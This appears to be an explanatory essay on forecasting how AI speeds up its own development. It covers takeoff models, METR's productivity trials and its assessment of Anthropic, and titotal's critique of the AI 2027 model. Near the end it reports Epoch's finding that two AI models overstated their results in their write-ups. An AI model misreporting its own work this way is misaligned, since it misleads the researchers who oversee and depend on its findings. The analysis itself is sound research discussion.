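Software's share of past progress matters less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence that this share is high. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that, according to a later clarification, this figure includes reinforcement learning. If software accounted for 80% of past growth, software progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast to double overall progress, and the starting uplift would be about 5.

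### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model separates coding from research taste, which Cotra's calculation combines. The project's model has three stages but uses the same formulas in all of them.

The first stage ends with AC. It starts from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the horizon AC requires. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's own contribution to research, and the chance that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

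The second stage ends with the SAR, when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste is when AC arrives, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research.

The third stage runs from SAR to superintelligence. Further improvements in coding matter less and less by then, so a fast takeoff usually needs what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone keeps doubling AI's contribution to the speed of research, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Whether this happens depends on how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The group estimated how quickly taste improves from how fast AI had moved through the human range on other skills.

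In the December 2025 version from AI Futures Project, each doubling took less time than the last in 38% of simulations. In the median simulation, each took 20% longer. The model behind AI 2027 had assumed that each took about 30% less time, and doublings sped up at least that much in only 17% of the new simulations. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings (a thousandfold increase) take 10 months when each is 30% shorter than the last, 30 months when all are equal, and six and a half years when each is 20% longer.

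The model's actual takeoffs are faster than the last figure suggests because the model also includes growth in the supply of chips and some benefit from better coding. With Lifland's parameters, it gave a 26% chance of going from AC to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60% by judgement, because the model leaves out AI that helps design and build chips, and because companies with vast amounts of labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

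The 38% figure depends heavily on intuition. Nobody has observed an AI with better research taste than the best people, so the model extrapolates beyond the human range from a pattern found within it. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and expected disputes about how to model takeoff to matter more than new data.

### A simpler model

Kwa found the 33-parameter AI Futures Model very complex and built a model with 8 parameters. Kwa's model uses the growth equation above and adds a curve for f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. As effective compute grows, f rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then approaches 100% without reaching it.

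Three of the model's assumptions are deliberately conservative: capability does not grow superexponentially unless the inputs do, AI never automates everything, and progress on one task can't make up for slowness on another. The model also doesn't treat research taste as a separate factor, so it can't produce a singularity from improvements in taste alone. Even so, most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. The note's opening gives late 2032 as the median date for more than 99% automation, but a later passage gives mid-2032.

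The two parameters that affect the date most are β and the amount of effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa measures the second by the increase needed to go from 50% automation to 73%, and his range for it runs from about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. Because of the shape of the curve, going from 50% to 99% then takes between a thousandfold and a 240-million-fold increase. Effective compute starts out growing 13-fold a year in the model, and at that rate the increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

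The labour share has little effect in these simulations, although it dominated Cotra's calculation. Labour and computing power both grow fast, so it matters less which of them contributes more to progress.

Kwa expected any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or someone deliberately slowed it. But he described his parameters as educated guesses, and thought it was probably impossible to test the model on past data because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

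Cotra's estimate is a partial check on the forecast. Kwa put automation at 25% to 50% in January 2026. A labour uplift of 10 corresponds to 90% automation, so if Cotra was right about Anthropic in November, the share there rose from at most 50% to 90% in ten months. Even if effective compute grew at twice the model's starting rate, that rise would be possible only near the fast end of Kwa's range. Either Cotra's estimate is too high or the forecast of late 2032 is too late, at least for Anthropic.

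### Tasks that resist automation

Kwa's model uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to relate automation to speed. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, the job goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the work makes the job twice as fast, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Nearly all the remaining time goes to the tasks that AI can't do. Software progress speeds up less than this because a shortage of chips limits how much extra labour helps. With α at 0.5, 90% automation makes software improve only about 3.2 times as fast.

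The usual reply is that Amdahl's law limits progress before SAR but not after it, because an AI with a serious weakness in some part of research isn't a SAR. This is correct, but the tasks that are hard to automate still delay SAR itself. Someone who thinks the last 5% of tasks will take a decade to automate should expect SAR a decade later.

Choosing goals is the most plausible candidate for such a task. Patel discussed the question with AI researchers John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill in September 2026. According to 张's Chinese account of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Schulman thought that deciding what a model ought to do would be the last job left to people. O'Neill didn't know whether AI could do open-ended research that starts new paradigms, as opposed to research with a measurable target. Millidge added that a self-sustaining loop must keep setting itself new goals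 and judging the results without going off course. Yet all three found it credible that AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years, so they saw these obstacles as limits on full automation more than on large speed-ups.

Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research needs less of this judgement than other sciences do. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so an AI that only settles well-defined problems does a limited part of their job. AI companies mainly want training methods that work, and they can test whether a method does. A critic objected that somebody must still define the right measure of success. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) pointed to how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers can compute this measure automatically, and improvements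 in it have carried over to many other abilities.

Kaplan's statement weakens this example. He describes prediction loss as an excellent research tool, but it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of how to solve science problems and write code. Patel also proposed broader tests, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. These would measure more of what matters, but an AI could take much longer to run them, and each is still an indirect measure of general ability.

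### Scarce experiment compute

Amdahl's law limits research speed less once AI can do every research task, but chips are still scarce. A million AI researchers who share one company's chips can each run only a few small experiments. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) adds that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, show their advantage only at large scale. Researchers limited to small experiments could therefore wrongly reject the next such idea.

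How much this matters depends on how far labour can stand in for computing power. The growth equation is of a type called Cobb-Douglas, in which enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. The alternative is a formula with a ceiling:

research output = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L and C both start at 1, and a more negative ρ means labour is a poorer substitute for computing power. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. The table shows how much research output rises when labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

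| Value of ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.15 | 2.9 | 13 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

According to Kwa, the AI Futures Model's median estimate is −0.15. With ten times the labour, roughly the uplift that Cotra inferred for Anthropic, this value gives almost the same result as Cobb-Douglas, but with a thousand times the labour it gives less than half as much. Forecasters therefore can't tell from present data which is right, although the answer could determine how far an intelligence explosion goes. A value of −1 looks hard to reconcile with what has happened at Anthropic, unless extra chips account for much of it.

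Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. An AI with excellent research taste could learn from one run what an average researcher learns from ten, which has the same effect as more chips. This is the most persuasive reply, and it is why the AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast depends so much on research taste. But computing power still matters. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that capping capabilities research at 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

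Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, does not think the evidence justifies confidence in a fast takeoff. He debated Kokotajlo in November 2026 on the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil said they disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI uses a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed real-world data so much more efficiently that it makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. This requires the loop of AI improving AI to continue through many tenfold improvements before it stalls. Erdil put the chance of such a singularity within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

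Kaplan's figures don't settle this in Kokotajlo's favour, even though they show frontier models improving without enormous training runs. Anthropic found its better algorithms while it was adding chips for research, and Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His figures are strong evidence that software can drive progress, but weak evidence that software would keep improving as fast if the supply of chips stopped growing.

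The assumption that data stays fixed is easier to challenge. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data accounted for more of the improvement than model design did. Most of the improvement from data came from better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. AI that does research could presumably do this work too, so a forecast of how AI speeds up its own development should include at least some improvement in data.

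Forecasters doubted the loop even when they assumed very capable AI. In a 2025 pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast over some two-year period before 2029. Ten superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, gave 8%. When both groups assumed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians rose to 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. The sample is tiny and the survey came before the acceleration at Anthropic, but it shows that people can agree on when AI will be able to do research and still disagree about what follows.

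### Why the range widens at both ends

A forecaster who extends a straight line has to estimate how much progress is still needed and how fast it will come. When AI does some of the research that improves AI, the forecaster also has to estimate whether the pace will rise or fall along the way.

If the pace of AI progress rises, the early dates move much closer. Cotra calculated that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. None of the constant doubling times in the earlier examples gives a date that soon.

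The late dates move further away because the growth equation also accounts for slowing growth in staff and computing power, which the straight line left out. Suppose α is 0.2, ζ is 0.7 and β is 0.65, which are near the middle of Kwa's ranges, and AI adds nothing further to research labour. While staff doubles each year and computing power grows 2.6-fold, effective compute grows about ninefold a year. Kwa assumes that staff growth falls to 10% a year after 2029 and that growth in computing power falls gradually to 25% a year by 2058. At those rates, effective compute would eventually grow by only about 64% a year, and the progress now made in one year would take four and a half years.

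A model that includes the loop therefore has to cover both possibilities, and which one occurs tends to vary with the date of automation. Among the AI Futures Model's simulations that reached SC in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened faster than in the AI 2027 model, about twice the share among all simulations. The same favourable parameters that bring automation early also make the loop strong afterwards. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this pattern was real. He pointed out that if automation comes late, companies will have built up enormous numbers of chips by then, and the takeoff could be extremely fast.

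## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Forecasters need to know today's speed-up because it is both the starting point for extending a trend and the first real evidence of how strong the feedback loop is. For example, Kokotajlo's uplift method puts AC 13 months away if coding uplift is 4, but only 4 months away if it is 12. Anthropic staff have since informally given the figure of 12 for their work as a whole.

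The speed-up is hard to measure because nobody can watch the same company do the same research without AI. AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. In a survey report, METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't that important to the project. METR therefore separates gains in speed from gains in value.

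The speed gain and the value gain can differ greatly. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on core work, which AI makes 1.5 times as fast, and 10 hours on dashboards and other extras, which it makes 10 times as fast. The same output would have taken 145 hours without AI, so the speed gain is about 3.6 times. If each hour of work replaced is worth a twentieth as much for the extras as for core work, the value of the week has risen by 25%. The value gain is closer to what forecasters need, but it is harder to estimate.

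### Controlled trials

METR has run two randomised trials, which don't require people to imagine working without AI. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, then compared the times. The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks. The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. The table gives the results from METR's February 2026 update, and its last column converts each change in time into a speed factor.

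| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no effect. METR thought AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

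The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Both kinds of selection hide large gains, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. Suppose the developers held back a third of their work from the study, and AI made that third ten times as fast while the rest took 4% less time. The true speed-up would be 1.5 instead of 1.04. For it to reach 4, they would have had to hold back more than four fifths of their work. The effect of leaving out developers who stayed away altogether is more uncertain, since they may have changed how they work the most.

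The recorded times also became unreliable because some developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR is considering a design in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or for none. This would stop developers from picking tasks, but METR expects it to worsen the problem of who volunteers.

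Neither trial took place inside an AI company or used the models that Anthropic's staff had in 2026, so those staff could gain more from AI than the participants did. The finding that matters most for judging later evidence is that developers in the first trial believed AI had saved them about 20% of their time, when it had made their work take about 20% longer.

### What staff report

Surveys are cheap and can reach people inside AI companies, but they have the same problem. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. They reported a median speed gain of 3x, while three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. The median respondent recalled a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025, although METR's trial was recording a slowdown among other developers at about that time.

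Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. METR could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random.

Anthropic's figures are higher and have risen fast. According to the LessWrong user wunan, an early survey in one of the company's system cards, the documents that accompany new models, found a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3 times among heavy users. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much as they would have without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects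 they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of the dashboards. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. The informal reports of about 12 times that Cotra cites came later, with newer internal models.

Taken literally, an uplift of 4 would help Anthropic as much as giving every technical employee four working hours for each hour that passes, including time for meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is very unlikely that the company had reached that level.

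People may instead be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 59% of Anthropic staff said that a task well suited to AI took at most a quarter of the time it would take without AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. If such tasks take up 60% of the time in a job and AI makes them four times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast.

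Surveys can also be falsely reassuring. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before automating all of it. It accepted the report's conclusion about risk, but on the basis of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

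The rise from 2 to 4 to 12 is more informative than any one of the numbers, because the trend would still be accurate if staff always overstated their uplift by the same factor. But Anthropic changed the sample and the circumstances between surveys, which may explain some of the rise. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

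### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also has records of merged code, which don't depend on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa estimated what an eightfold increase in code output implies for researchers, whose job is only partly coding. He assumed that they spent half their time on code before AI, that AI helps only with code, and that they divide their time to maximise research output. If research output is Cobb-Douglas in code and other work, the labour uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

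The answer barely changes with how easily code can substitute for other work. The table gives his model's results for three elasticities of substitution, where a higher number means extra code can more easily make up for a lack of other work.

| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times as fast | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times as fast | 50% | 2.8 |
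| 2 | 4.8 times as fast | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The effects of easier substitution and a smaller coding speed-up roughly cancel.

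The estimate is weak because it assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the figure for Anthropic is 1.8, the real increase in code falls to 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. A colleague of Kwa's thought that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it had very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6.

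Kwa replied that wordiness couldn't explain the latest rise. AI was already writing most of the code when output per person went from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8 times. This argument is good on wordiness but weaker on low-value code, which people write more of as coding takes less effort. Kwa settled on a factor of about 2.5 for coding agents alone, and thought that AI help with other work could raise the total.

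Counting the hours AI agents work would be an even worse measure than counting lines. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. People's attention now limits how much of the agents' work the company can use.

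### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve, rather than individual productivity. METR did this for Anthropic in an assessment published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks from mid-August working with Anthropic's data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

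METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these estimates of how much faster it has risen since October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 |
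| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only statistical noise under one set of choices, so the wider range in the third row better reflects the uncertainty. METR gave two explanations for the low figure in the last row. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case the central estimate exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its scores could be a better measure of real progress.

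The size of the labour uplift behind the acceleration depends heavily on which explanation is right. Cotra calculates that, if software accounted for half of past progress, a 1.4-fold speed-up in progress requires an initial labour uplift of only about 3-fold, while a 1.9-fold speed-up requires about 8-fold. A 3-fold uplift is close to what Kwa inferred from the code.

Including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. It also made it hard to defend the view that capabilities jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate, which Mowshowitz notes could be argued from public models alone. An outsider who tracks only released models would have seen the acceleration later and found it less convincing.

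METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. If this means that AI supplied 80% of the extra progress, AI alone gives a speed-up of about 1.7, and the initial labour uplift falls from 8 to about 6. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. That doesn't answer Tadepalli's objection, which was about the chips researchers use for experiments.

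### What the redactions mean for outsiders

The public can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential details from helping other developers move faster. Cotra notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz says they also cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

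An outside forecaster therefore has to treat the conclusion as expert testimony. Suppose that before the report she gave a 25% chance that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. She thinks METR would reach that conclusion 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if false. The report should raise her estimate to 57%. She shouldn't raise it again for the AECI figures, because METR had already taken them into account.

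She also has to decide how far to trust METR's reading of evidence she can't see. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Lorica reports that METR also couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The hidden evidence justifies taking the conclusion more seriously than the public numbers alone would, but not treating it as settled.

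The redactions most hinder forecasts of whether the speedup will continue. A doubling that came from better coding tools might level off once people become the bottleneck, while one that came from AI choosing better experiments might keep growing. The public evidence doesn't show which is the case. METR said it saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't examine the analysis behind that statement.

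Because of an outside review, the public knows more about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research than it otherwise would. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called exceeding 2 plausible, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with that figure, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

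The difference mattered for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

More regular disclosure could settle some of these questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Outsiders could use the figures on computing power to test Tadepalli's explanation if the figures separated experiments from large training runs and went back to before October 2025.

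### Tests of research ability

Results from direct tests of AI's research ability depend on how much of the problem people have already solved for the AI. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. People set the goal and the scoring method in advance, and the size of the speedup depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

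Another Anthropic experiment gave agents the more open problem of finding ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

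Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

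Epoch's task had a measurable goal, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain the low scores. The scores may be low partly because the models were compared with a method that became known, which is the best of many attempts by many research groups. A typical researcher with the same budget might also fall far short of it. The scores therefore show that these models couldn't match a successful human idea on demand, but not that they are worse than an average researcher.

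Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to a whole project in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents worked on two research questions that humans had answered but not yet published. They did all the engineering, but the researchers who had answered the questions rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failures fit the other evidence, because the agents could carry out the work but didn't produce research that experts on the question would accept.

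Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement on individual research decisions. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, asked various models what they would have done next, and had another copy of Claude compare their suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If one decision in five is a detour, a model that wins 64% of the time on detours and 20% elsewhere would beat the researcher on about 29% of all decisions.

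### Fast progress despite weak research judgement

Models that fail at open-ended research can still speed up a company's research, because people do the part the models are bad at. An Anthropic employee said that people come up with the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Anthropic argues that this division of labor covers most of the work, because breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart and most progress between them is incremental.

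Faster testing also makes good judgement less important. A researcher who can try twenty ideas in the time one used to take doesn't need to choose as well, as long as there are enough chips to run the experiments. And a company can throw away an agent's failed attempts, whereas Epoch counted them, as did Kirgis and colleagues.

The contrast comes partly from what was measured. METR's conclusion is about progress on well-specified tasks, where AI does best, so progress on open-ended tasks may have sped up less. Anthropic's staff also use internal models stronger than the ones Epoch tested.

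This explanation fits a modest labour uplift better than a very large one. By Amdahl's law, if choosing directions and judging results used to take a fifth of researchers' time and AI doesn't help with either, the uplift can't exceed 5. For an uplift of 10, those tasks must have taken at most a tenth, unless AI already helps with them or extra experiments make up for poor choices. Anyone who accepts the staff reports of 12 should therefore expect AI to do better on the next tests like Epoch's. If it doesn't, the true uplift is more likely to be near the 2 to 3 that Kwa inferred from the code.

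Epoch found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 overstated their results in their write-ups, so a researcher who delegates experiments to such agents still has to check their findings. That takes human attention, which Wilmers and colleagues identified as the bottleneck. The need for checking matters little for coding tasks with good tests, and therefore for AC. But a SAR would have to judge its own results well enough that nobody needed to check them.

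## Model error, judgement and expert disagreement

Labour uplift is one of many quantities that forecasters don't know precisely. They usually give each one a range rather than a single value, then use a Monte Carlo simulation to work out what the ranges imply for the date. A computer picks a random value from each range, runs the model with those values and records the date the model gives for the milestone. The dates from thousands of runs form a distribution.

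The earlier worked example of a horizon trend illustrates this. It started from an 80% horizon of 3 hours in April 2026 and assumed that AC needs a horizon of one work-year and that each doubling takes four months. Suppose the forecaster is 80% sure that the doubling time is between 2.7 and 6 months, and 80% sure that the threshold is between a tenth of a work-year and ten work-years. If both quantities are lognormally distributed and independent, the simulated median is 37 months, or spring 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2027 to mid-2031.

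All of these runs assume that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate until it reaches the threshold. If growth stalls, or if AC needs something that METR's tasks don't measure, the true date could be decades later than the date in almost every run, and more runs wouldn't reveal this. The distribution covers parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into the model, but not model error, which is the chance that the model has the wrong structure or contains a mistake.

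A forecaster can add model error by hand:

chance of arrival by a date = p × (chance according to the model) + (1 − p) × (chance if the model is wrong)

Suppose the model has a 75% probability of being right (p = 0.75), and that if it is wrong, the wait is lognormal with a median of 15 years and a sigma of 1. The overall median then moves only six months later, to autumn 2029, but the 90th percentile moves 14 years later, to 2045.

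The simulation can't supply p, so the forecaster has to guess it. AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has so far. In the rule's simplest mathematical form, a trend that has held for T years has a T ÷ (T + t) chance of holding for another t years. METR's trend goes back about seven years, which gives it a 70% chance of lasting three more years but only a 23% chance of lasting until 2050. The group still runs its simulations into the 2050s, but acknowledges that reality is more likely to depart from the model the further ahead the simulations run.

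Modellers can turn some model error into parameter uncertainty by adding a parameter for a doubtful assumption. The AI Futures Project did this for the shape of horizon growth, the parameter that can move its AC date from 2028 to 2049. This only works once someone has noticed that the assumption is doubtful, which often takes an outsider.

### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind AI 2027, after reading its code and documentation. The model's developers paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* answered the critique at length that December.

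titotal objected most strongly to the superexponential curve. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later one 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. One reader of the forecast changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. SC's most likely arrival date in the simulation was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

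The authors replied that how hard the next doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This fixes the nanosecond example, because going back 36 doublings makes the first one last about 16 years, and the horizon then takes 163 years to become infinite. But it doesn't justify making each doubling 10% shorter than the last. That figure matters a great deal, because the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%. The original simulation used 10% in every superexponential run, so its distribution of dates left out one of the largest uncertainties. Lifland later gave this parameter a range.

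titotal also argued that the data were too thin for so complicated a model. METR had published 11 data points, and the model had at least nine parameters. To show the problem, titotal fitted two different curves to the same points, each with three parameters. They fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors agreed with this part of the critique. They defended the extra parameters on the ground that a forecaster who leaves out an important factor has to adjust for it by intuition later, where readers can't inspect it.

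The most consequential mistake came to light when titotal ran the model backwards. The model implied that AI had made research run at only about 0.6 times its normal speed in 2022, which nobody believed. The authors traced this to a bug in how the code filled in the research speed-up between early 2025, when it was about 1.1, and SC, when Lifland expected 8.5. The code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, 3.06, as the halfway value. Lifland had meant to apply the geometric mean only to the excess over 1, which gives 1.87. The bug therefore made the model greatly overstate how much AI would speed up research on the way to SC.

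Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date for SC by nine months. All the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. They included others prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own. Every run of the original simulation contained the bug, so the width of the distribution did not reflect the error.

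Later revisions supported much of the critique. In the December 2025 model, AI has a much smaller effect on research before SC, partly because the old model also did not account for ideas getting harder to find. The SC date moved by five years when the group replaced the old model, and these changes account for about two of those years. The group also dropped a component that appeared to extrapolate scores on RE-Bench, METR's collection of AI research engineering problems. titotal had pointed out that the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates for this step instead of the fitted curve.

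The authors moved further from titotal on the superexponential curve. They had given it 45% of the weight, and by December they thought it deserved more, mainly because of the argument that AI's horizon must eventually become infinite. They conceded that their original reasoning was underdeveloped, and withdrew one of their arguments, which was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. Titotal had shown that this supported the opposite conclusion, since shorter delays would make progress look faster than it is when measured by release dates.

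The corrections didn't settle whether the original date was too early. By August 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AC, an easier milestone than SC, was November 2027. A critic can be right about a model's errors and still have little idea whether its forecast is too early or too late, because undiscovered errors may bias it in the opposite direction.

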